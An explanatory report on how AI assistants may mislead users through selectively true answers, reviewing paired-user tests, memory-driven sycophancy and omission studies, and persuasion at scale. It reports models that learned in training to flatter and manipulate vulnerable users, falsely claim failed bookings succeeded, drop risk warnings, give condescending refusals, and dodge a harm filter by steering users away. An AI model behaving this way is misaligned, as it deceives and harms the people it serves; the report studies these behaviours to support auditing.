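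Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out that the model internally represents its users. Garg trained a classifier on short sequences from the text of the same conversations, using nothing from inside the model. It identified the users' traits 92% to 98% of the time, about as well as the probes did. The text alone revealed the traits because the language model that played the users had instructions to make them show.

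Altering these numbers provides separate evidence, because it changes the answers. But the researchers chose how large the alterations were, so the result doesn't show how much a model's own inferences about a user normally affect its answers. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the method to 13 traits in three newer open models and compares its alterations with random ones. Outsiders can't examine most commercial chatbots internally in this way, so they have to compare the answers.

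### The paired-user test

A paired-user test asks the same question as two different users and compares the answers. To test a chatbot on statins, for example, a researcher could ask whether to take one, first as someone who fears side effects and then as someone who fears a heart attack. Both users would have the same age, cholesterol level and medical history, so both would need the same facts. The researcher would list those facts in advance, including the rate of muscle pain on a placebo and the added risk of diabetes. The researcher would then record which facts each answer included, which came first, and how much space or strong language each fact received.

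Models often answer the same question differently each time, so the researcher should also ask it several times as the same user. A difference between the answers given to different users suggests that the model is responding to who is asking only if it is larger than the difference between repeated answers to one user.

The measured effect of a user's profile also depends on the user chosen for comparison. In Cahyono's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out a critical fact in 16% of its answers when its memory held only the facts relevant to the question. Adding notes that described the user as anxious and bad with numbers raised this to 38%, but adding three irrelevant notes instead raised it to 28%. More than half of the 22-point increase could therefore have come from the presence of extra notes rather than their content.

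Researchers often use another language model to score the answers, but this works badly for detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight kinds of AI judge on clinical notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting missing content. The task is easier for a judge with a list of required facts, because it only needs to look for each one.

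### Users who seem to know less

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. On science questions, the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

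Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It sometimes told them that a question was outside their life experience, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. Condescending or mocking language appeared in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

These results show that a model's impression of a user can affect the information it provides, but they are not evidence of misleading true statements, because a wrong answer is false and a user who is refused an answer knows that something is missing. The researchers acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. The models also date from 2024. Later work has used more natural cues to users' identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) drew these cues from real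 people's messages to chatbots and examined answers on subjects such as medicine, law and salaries.

In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated omissions from errors. They rewrote 60 low-risk health questions, such as how the HPV vaccine works and who can have it, in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial language, and with signs of high or low health literacy. The high-literacy versions included medical terms and clear context, while the low-literacy versions were requests for the same information in less technical, less organized language.

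Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered every question. Their answers to people with low health literacy consistently left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 answers and found no factual errors. A test for false statements would therefore have given both groups' answers the same score.

Simpler wording doesn't explain this result, because the scoring did not penalize plain language. Xu and colleagues also instructed the models to adapt their language to the user but keep the medical content the same. This reduced oversimplified answers in most models, but the largest reductions were only about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen.

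*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) compared answers given to patients with answers given to doctors. One patient had ten days of an anti-anxiety drug left and no doctor willing to prescribe more, and asked how to reduce the dose safely. In all five of its answers, Claude Opus warned that stopping suddenly was dangerous and suggested ways to get a prescription, but openly refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, all five answers gave a schedule and warned that ten days was too short to stop safely.

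Across 22 such pairs, all five models Gringras could compare did more harm by omission to patients than to doctors. The average gap was 0.38 points on a 0-to-4 scale when Claude Opus scored the answers and 0.22 when Gemini 3 Flash did. Answers to patients also left out more of the important steps that conflicted with the models' safety training, by 13 percentage points, with no clear difference for other steps. But the two versions of each case also differed in wording and some clinical details, so the user's identity may not explain the whole gap.

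These models told doctors more than patients. Caution explains this better than the listener's prior knowledge does, since a doctor can supervise the treatment and a patient may be alone. If the models had been leaving out facts because the listener already knew them and could safely hear less, they would have told doctors less. The patient asking about the anti-anxiety drug also knew what the model was withholding, so had no reason to form a false belief.

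### What a remembered profile changes

Jain and colleagues tested whether models agree with users more when they know more about them. They gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, based on Reddit posts whose writers other Reddit users had judged to have behaved badly. Each account ended by asking whether the writer was wrong. With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested no wrongdoing in 30% of its answers. Adding a memory profile drawn from a student's real conversations raised that share by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

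The profiles may not explain all of the increase in agreement. The full conversations contained more information about each student, but they raised agreement by only 12, 2 and 4 points in the same three models. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may have mattered more than the information. As with the hidden sensors, a control using someone else's data would have tested this.

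Their second test is closer to selective disclosure. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini had to choose and explain one policy that the US government could adopt on a subject such as immigration or taxes. Access to a student's conversations did not by itself bring the explanations closer to the student's views, but they did come closer, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, when the model could accurately infer the student's politics. This suggests that what the model inferred about the user affected its choice of content, although students with easily inferred politics may also have differed in other ways. Someone who hears about one policy that suits their views also does not necessarily come to believe anything false.

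Several other tests of memory measured errors. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) added a user's mistaken belief to a model's memory before asking a factual question, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found up to 40% higher rates of sycophancy with memory systems than when the same conversations were directly available to the model. The systems tended to store a user's misconception but lose the correction that went with it.

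Cahyono's experiment is the clearest paired-user test of omission. It used 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three critical facts that could change the decision or protect the user. In one, a person with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and the critical facts include the danger of carbon monoxide. The experiment kept the question and the relevant facts about the user the same and changed only the other notes in the model's memory. The table shows how many answers left out at least one critical fact.

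| Model | No other notes | "Prefers short, simple answers" | Three irrelevant notes | Anxious and bad with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 28% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 6% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 14% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 7% | 10% |

The preference for short answers increased omissions in every model, and 78% to 96% of the answers that left out a critical fact gave no sign of the omission. The notes about anxiety and numbers, which didn't ask for brevity, made a clear difference compared with irrelevant notes for Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude. Text from outside sources can also be stored in memory as if it were the user's own preference, and this led to even more omissions in some models.

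Most of the increase in omissions came from shorter answers. Gemini's typical answer shrank from 482 words to 38 when its memory contained the preference for brevity. Across all the models, notes about the user's preferences or traits increased omissions by 14 percentage points, but by only 3 points when Cahyono compared answers of equal length. The increases at equal length were larger for Gemini (10 points) and DeepSeek (6 points). Even a very short answer can include a warning, as in Gemini's 23-word reply about the generator, which included the advice to keep it at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors.

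The preference for brevity also led models to choose for the user more often. In 20 of the decisions, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, the right choice depended on the user's priorities. With no other notes, the models recommended an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. With the preference for short answers, the share rose to 38% for Gemini and 33% for DeepSeek.

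Cahyono didn't show that these omissions lead to worse decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan based on each answer, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, whatever was in the first model's memory. But GPT-6 Luna could fill in missing warnings from its own knowledge, which someone who has never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning can't do.

### Targeting learned in training

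The models in these tests received a description of the user and adapted to it. Williams and Carroll trained small open models on feedback from simulated users, and those models learned on their own which users to treat differently. The training covered four settings, and the models' behavior depended on the setting.

- *Therapy.* Users described an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The model learned to encourage them and stopped discussing the consequences.
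- *Booking.* A tool for booking tickets failed without the user seeing the error. The model learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should travel at all, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- *Politics.* The model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied.

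The behavior included falsehoods, omissions and flattery. The researchers tracked different behaviors in each setting, so their results don't show how much of the behavior overall was selective truth and how much was falsehood. The behavior in the advice setting came closest to misleading true statements, and the clearest lies were in the booking setting.

In the therapy setting, the model targeted the 2% of users who were open to manipulation. It recognized them from background details. Much of what it told them was encouragement and advice, which are neither true nor false, and it didn't mention the risks.

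Williams and Carroll tried to fix the problem by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. A developer who penalizes only false statements might get a similar result.

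Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A paired-user test would find the difference only if it included the right kind of user. If an auditor picks n users at random, the chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 2% of the population is

1 − 0.98^n

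Bringing this to 95% takes about 150 users, and an auditor could easily mistake one unusual answer among 150 for noise. An auditor who suspects that a model targets dependent or gullible users would do better to write pairs that differ in exactly that trait.

### Good service or misleading selection

Adapting an answer to its reader often helps the reader. Someone who asks for short answers should usually get them, and an anxious patient may take in more from three clear sentences than from a page of risks. A paired-user test would find a difference in both cases. To decide whether the difference is misleading, a researcher also needs to know how each missing fact would have affected the user's beliefs.

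If a model is serving the user well, the missing facts should be ones that the user already knows or that would hardly affect their decision. The researcher could test this by showing people each fact and measuring how far it moves them. Let w be the number of points by which a fact makes this kind of user more willing to take a statin, with a negative value if it makes them less willing. The slant of an answer is then

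slant = average w of the facts it includes − average w of the facts it omits

Suppose six facts have values of +3, +2, +1, −1, −2 and −3. An answer that includes only the three positive facts has a slant of 2 − (−2) = 4. One that includes only the +3 and −3 facts has a slant of zero, so it leaves the user with less information but doesn't push them either way.

Comparing the slant of answers given to different users would help narrow down the explanation. In the earlier statin example, answers written to serve a sponsor would all favor the drug, while answers written to please users would be slanted against it for the woman and toward it for the man. Answers that were merely too short would have no consistent slant. None of the paired-user studies described here measured slant. Cahyono showed that critical facts go missing, but not whether the remaining ones favor one side.

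Even a consistent slant wouldn't show why the model slants its answers. The woman might hear more about muscle pain because the model learned to please users, because a company told it to discourage her, or because it took her fear as a request for information about side effects. A paired-user test changes only the user, so all three causes could produce the same pair of answers.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it leaves things out of consideration for the user. In Cahyono's tests, when DeepSeek's memory described the user as anxious, 61% to 78% of its reasoning texts included a decision to leave something out because of the user, compared with 1% without such notes. But the models that Williams and Carroll trained to seek approval also cited the user's well-being in their reasoning, even when they were encouraging harmful behavior.

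To identify the purpose, researchers have to change the aim while keeping the users the same. A developer could run the same pairs before and after training a model on user ratings, or with and without a sponsor's instructions. If the answers leaned toward what each user hoped to hear after the training on ratings but not before, that training would be the cause. Outside auditors can rarely run this comparison, because they usually have access only to the finished product.

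## One system addressing millions of people

An auditor running a paired-user test can compare a few thousand answers, while each of the largest assistants serves more than a billion people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) announced in August that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Adding the two figures would overstate the total because many people use both.

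With so many users, even a rare effect reaches many people. If an assistant leaves 0.1% of a billion users with a false belief, it has misled a million people. Chandra and colleagues made this point about delusional spirals, and it applies equally to misleading true statements.

### What the multiplication leaves out

The figure of a million is correct only if the 0.1% is a share of all users. Experiments measure only the effect on people who have a particular conversation. To estimate the effect across all users, we also have to know how many of them have that conversation, how long the effect lasts and whether it is in the same direction for everyone.

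Suppose 5% of 1.2 billion users, or 60 million people, ask about statins in a year, and the answer gives 1% of them, or 600,000, a false belief. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the same share of these people keep the false belief, 240,000 are still misled a month later. If 60% of those 240,000 think the drug is worse than it is and 40% think it is better, the two groups number 144,000 and 96,000, and the net movement against the drug is 48,000 people.

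For a medicine, the total of 240,000 matters, because one person taking a drug unnecessarily doesn't help another who refuses a drug they need. In a referendum on drug prices, mistaken votes in opposite directions would cancel out, so only the net 48,000 could change the result.

An average shift in opinion also doesn't show how many people were persuaded. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, personal data added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect of conversations. Everyone might have moved by an extra 0.43 points, which would change few decisions, or one person in 100 might have moved by an extra 43 points.

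A large audience also multiplies the effect of conversations that use no personal data, and that effect was far larger than the extra effect of adding the data. Any slanted assistant with a large audience is therefore a concern, whether or not it has a good listener model.

### One aim for everyone, or a different one for each

The direction of the effect depends on the assistant's aim. Suppose two equally large groups rate how likely it is that a new tax will raise prices. One group starts at 40 out of 100 and the other at 60, and someone with all the facts would say 50. An assistant can move each person by five points using selected facts. It might have the same aim for everyone, such as convincing them that prices will rise, or it might give each user facts that support the view they already hold.

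| | First group | Second group | Average | Gap between groups | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Common aim | 45 | 65 | 55 | 20 | 10 |
| Following the audience | 35 | 65 | 50 | 30 | 15 |

A poll that reported only average opinion would detect the common aim but not an assistant that followed its audience, while a measure of polarization would detect only the latter. The common aim also leaves the average error unchanged, because it moves the first group closer to the truth by as much as it moves the second group away. The naive buyer's total errors also stayed the same in the two-attribute model.

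An assistant that follows its audience leaves the average unchanged only if the two sides are evenly balanced. If 70% of people start at 60, 30% start at 40, and each person moves five points further toward their own side, the average rises by two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). The assistant then strengthens the majority's existing belief, though nobody chose that outcome.

These predictions compare talking to a slanted assistant with having no conversation at all. Real conversations may also contain facts that bring people together, as conversations with Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot did.

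An assistant can have both kinds of aim at once. Training on user ratings rewards it for following the audience, and advertising could add a common aim. In Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, Google's chief executive says the company's approach to AI in its search engine is to build the experience first, "followed by monetization". Alphabet's results did not mention advertising in the Gemini app.

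### Winning over voters who want opposite things

A speaker can also get people to make the same choice by giving them different beliefs. Political campaigns did this long before chatbots. In 1960, John F. Kennedy's campaign distributed two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights to African American churches. George W. Bush's 2004 campaign wrote to evangelical Christian households about his opposition to gay marriage. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) uses these examples to introduce a model of what a candidate can gain from private messages that contain no false statements.

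In the model, a challenger has a plan that would move policy in one direction or the other, and voters choose between the plan and the status quo. The challenger knows exactly what the plan would do. He can describe it vaguely, by giving a range of possible outcomes, but the range must include the true one.

Titova's main numerical example works well as a dispute over a local tax. The plan might change the tax by anything from a $100 cut to a $100 rise, with every amount equally likely. One group of voters wants a $20 cut, and another wants a $40 rise to pay for better services. The challenger needs both groups to win. Voters dislike outcomes more the further they are from what they want, and a miss twice as large is four times as bad. If v is the change a voter wants and x is the change the plan would make, the voter's gain from the plan compared with the status quo is

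gain = 2vx − x²

When it is true, the challenger tells the first group that the plan lies between a $40 cut and a $20 rise, which averages to a $10 cut. Over the whole range, x² averages 400 and 2vx averages 2 × (−20) × (−10), which is also 400. The average gain is therefore zero, and these voters are just willing to approve. When it is true, he tells the second group that the plan lies between a $40 cut and an $80 rise, which averages to a $20 rise. Their average gain is 1,600 − 1,600, or zero, so they are also just willing to approve.

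Both statements are true whenever the plan's effect is between a $40 cut and a $20 rise. That range covers $60 of the possible $200, so the challenger wins 30% of the time.

He would never win with public messages. Since x² is never negative, voters who want a cut approve only if they expect a cut on average, and those who want a rise approve only if they expect a rise on average. Voters who have all heard the same message can't expect both.

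If the plan is really a $10 rise, the first group would reject it if they knew, because it is $30 away from what they want and the status quo is only $20 away. If it is really a $10 cut, the second group would reject it. Whenever the challenger wins with a plan that changes the tax at all, one group has approved something it would have rejected with full information.

These wary voters know how the challenger chooses his messages and draw the right conclusions from them. The first group approves because, given what they have heard, a cut is twice as likely as a rise. Like the judge in Bayesian persuasion, they have accurate expectations on average and still make the choice the sender wants.

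### Why the listener model and the truth both matter

Knowing the voters makes a much bigger difference here than in most experiments on personalization. If the challenger mixed up his lists and sent each group the other's message, both would reject the plan, because the first group would expect a $20 rise and the second a $10 cut. He would also lose if he didn't know who wanted what and sent everyone the same message.

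Private messages give the challenger an advantage only in some elections. Suppose 35% of voters want a tax cut, 35% want a rise and 30% are happy with the tax as it is. Neither group wanting a change is a majority, so the challenger has to win over both, which he can do only with private messages. If 55% wanted a cut, he could win with a public message whenever the plan suited them. If 55% were happy with the tax, he would lose whatever he said. Experiments that average over a whole population could easily miss an effect that matters only when a candidate needs votes from opposing groups.

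Polarization helps the challenger because voters who are further from the status quo will accept a wider range of alternatives. If the second group wanted a $50 rise instead of $40, his best chance of winning would increase from 30% to about 34%. An assistant that followed its audience and made people want more extreme policies would therefore make this strategy more effective for someone else.

The strategy also depends on statements that voters can verify. Titova notes that a challenger whose messages can't be verified can't use private messages to win an election like this one. Voters know he would say whatever suited him, so they would ignore his messages. A rule that bans only false statements wouldn't prevent the strategy and might make his messages more credible.

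Publishing all the messages would stop it. Each group would see what the challenger had told the other, so everyone would know that the plan lay between a $40 cut and a $20 rise. The voters who want a rise would then expect a $10 cut and reject the plan. This works without anyone catching the challenger in a lie, because the second message contains what the first left out.

Titova's 30% is the most the challenger can achieve, and he does worse in some other outcomes of the model. Only the challenger sends private messages. Titova cites earlier research in which two evenly matched candidates both sent them and voters learned everything. The voters in the model also don't tell each other what they heard, though neighbors who disagree about a tax might well do that.

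Publication is harder to apply to an assistant. A campaign can put its advertisements in a public archive, but an archive of conversations would expose people's questions about their health and money, and it would be too large for anyone to read. Auditors could run the paired-user test and publish the answers that different test users receive. That would reveal a consistent slant, but it wouldn't show a person what the assistant had left out of their own conversation.

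### What a single operator adds

Doctors, teachers and salespeople also select facts, and together they speak to millions, but their slants differ and partly cancel out. Suppose 1,000 advisers have independent slants, each typically about five points in one direction or the other. Their average slant is typically 5/√1000, or about 0.16 points. If one system with a slant of five points replaces them all, the average is five points. The typical person's advice is no worse than before, but the errors no longer cancel out across the population.

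When millions of people use one system, it is also harder to discover an error by asking someone else. A patient who doubts one doctor can see another. If two friends ask the same assistant and it has the same aim for every user, they hear the same slant and may take the agreement as confirmation. If it adapts to each user, they may hear different facts, but they won't notice unless they compare answers.

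A central operator can also learn from many conversations what works on which kind of listener. An experiment needs about 43,000 conversations to reliably detect a gain of 0.43 points. If one in a thousand of a service's 1.2 billion weekly users discussed a subject, the operator would have 1.2 million conversations in a week, enough for 27 such experiments. No campaign has this much data on how individuals respond to arguments, and Tappin and colleagues targeted advertisements successfully with far less.

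The operator would still have to observe the outcome it wants to influence. It can see whether someone rates an answer well, keeps talking or buys a recommended product, but it can seldom see what they believe a month later. Systems that learn from this data are therefore likely to become good at pleasing people and selling them things before they become good at changing political opinions.

An operator runs several models, and users on different plans may get different answers. Rijo reports that since October 9, 2026, people with free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they could previously use. Cahyono found the highest rate of missing critical facts in an earlier Flash-Lite model, though the newer version may not have the same weakness. An audit of a company's best model may reveal little about the one most people use.

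### Accurate posts with a large audience

The best evidence that the number of people who see a post can matter more than whether it is false comes from social media. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how much different posts reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. It compared links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links that made vaccines look bad, such as a news story about a healthy doctor who died after being vaccinated. Such a story can be accurate and still leave readers thinking that these deaths are much more common than they are.

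The researchers ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how vaccine content changed their intentions to get vaccinated. They then used ratings from members of the public and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of 13,206 links. Finally, they weighted each link's predicted effect by how often people had viewed the link on Facebook.

Flagged links did more harm per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged vaccine-skeptical content lowered the average Facebook user's intention to be vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points, about 46 times the 0.05-point drop from flagged content. Total harm is the harm per view multiplied by views, so if flagged links were, for example, twice as harmful per view, unflagged links would have needed around 90 times as many views to produce that difference. Much of the unflagged content came from mainstream news outlets, according to MIT Sloan (2024).

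In an exploratory analysis, Allen and colleagues estimated that as many as three million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-skeptical content. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between the two kinds of content because it also depends on how often people act on their intentions. Fact-checkers also don't examine everything, so the unflagged content may have included some false claims. The 46-fold difference therefore can't be attributed entirely to misleading true statements.

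Nobody wrote these stories for individual readers, although Facebook's algorithm influenced who saw them. They show that a misleading true statement can do great harm without a listener model if enough people see it, and why a system that removes false statements may leave most of the harm in place. However, an assistant's users, unlike a newspaper's readers, can ask it how rare such deaths are.

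### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

AI political persuasion is naturally compared with what campaigns already do. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the first of two experiments, some people talked with a chatbot, while others saw an unrelated video or a blank page. For the immigration issue, another group watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds.

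The immigration video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The minimum wage comparison is indirect, because a technical fault prevented the campaign video from playing. The chatbots moved 13.6% of people to the opposing side, and the researchers estimated the video's effect at 5.9 points by adjusting the result of an earlier study for differences between the two samples.

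The second experiment tested newer models, which argued against each person's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The effects varied enough between issues to make these averages imprecise, but Claude came first and Grok last on every issue. All four companies have since released much stronger models.

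These effects are larger than those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments partly because the researchers here recorded only whether a person supported the policy at all, so someone who moved from neutral to slight agreement counted as fully persuaded. They also measured opinions immediately. The conversations took longer than the video, and a typical chatbot wrote over 600 words, so some of the chatbots' advantage may have come from getting more of people's attention.

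Chen and colleagues found no overall gain in persuasion from telling models to use facts and evidence. The instruction may have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose persuasive effect was 20.3 points with it and 17.4 without it, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. Across the conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion, while suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest. This doesn't prove that the suggestions worked, because a chatbot may suggest actions mainly to people who already seem persuaded. If they did work, much of a chatbot's influence would come from sentences that are neither true nor false, which a rule about accuracy wouldn't cover.

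The researchers didn't restrict the models to true statements in any of these conversations, and they didn't vary what the models knew about people. The results are evidence about how much influence a system could have at scale, but they don't show how much a listener model would add.

### Cost and reach

A persuasive chatbot is of little use to a campaign if nobody talks to it. In a 2025 framework for assessing how persuasive chatbots might endanger democracy, Chen, Kalla and colleagues included the cost of getting people's attention. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional campaign methods, but concluded that traditional methods were much easier to scale up.

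Suppose a campaign contacts 1,000 people. If 20 agree to talk to a chatbot and it persuades 20% of them, the chatbot persuades four people. If 300 see an advertisement and it persuades 13.5% of them, the advertisement persuades about 40. The campaign could pay less per person persuaded by the chatbot and still be unable to persuade as many people with it.

This limit applies to a campaign that has to find its own audience. The company behind a popular assistant already has one, and each additional conversation costs it very little. The estimate is no reassurance about what such a company, or someone who gained control of its system, could do.

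### Engagement, rivals and repairs

People choose whether to talk to an assistant and what to talk about. Most conversations are not about politics, and an assistant that kept raising it would annoy its users. The assistant that argued against its users' political views over eight weeks had little effect. Users' control over the conversation protects them less when they ask for advice about medicines, insurance or a purchase, because they intend to act on the answer.

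Other sources can also correct what an assistant leaves out. Rival systems have become more important in the United States. ChatGPT's share of prompts to seven assistants there fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%, according to figures from the research company Comscore in Rijo's article. Comscore didn't disclose its margins of error. Two companies still received four-fifths of the prompts. A rival also corrects an omission only if the user consults it about the same question, and people who don't suspect an omission have little reason to do that. If one user in ten checks an answer elsewhere and finds the missing fact 70% of the time, only 7% of users learn what they had missed.

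Competition corrects misleading omissions better when someone has an interest in supplying the missing fact, as the other candidate does in an election. In the formal models, competing sellers could protect even unwary buyers if they were evenly matched. But rival assistants that all learn to please their users may leave out the same unwelcome facts.

The strongest argument for a central system is that its operator can repair a fault for everyone at once. Correcting a bad habit among thousands of doctors takes years of training, while a company can change its model in a day. The operator may also have a record of what the assistant told each user and could send the missing fact to those who need it, whereas a newspaper doesn't know who read a misleading story. Costello and colleagues' second chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation, reduced the false beliefs that conversation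 had created.

The operator first has to notice the fault and want to fix it. A slant that increases sales or user ratings may look like an improvement in the company's own figures. Delay also affects more people when the audience is large. If 60 million people a year ask about statins and the company takes three months to find a slant in the answers, about 15 million people will have asked by then. The corrected version could have a different fault, which would reach everyone just as quickly.
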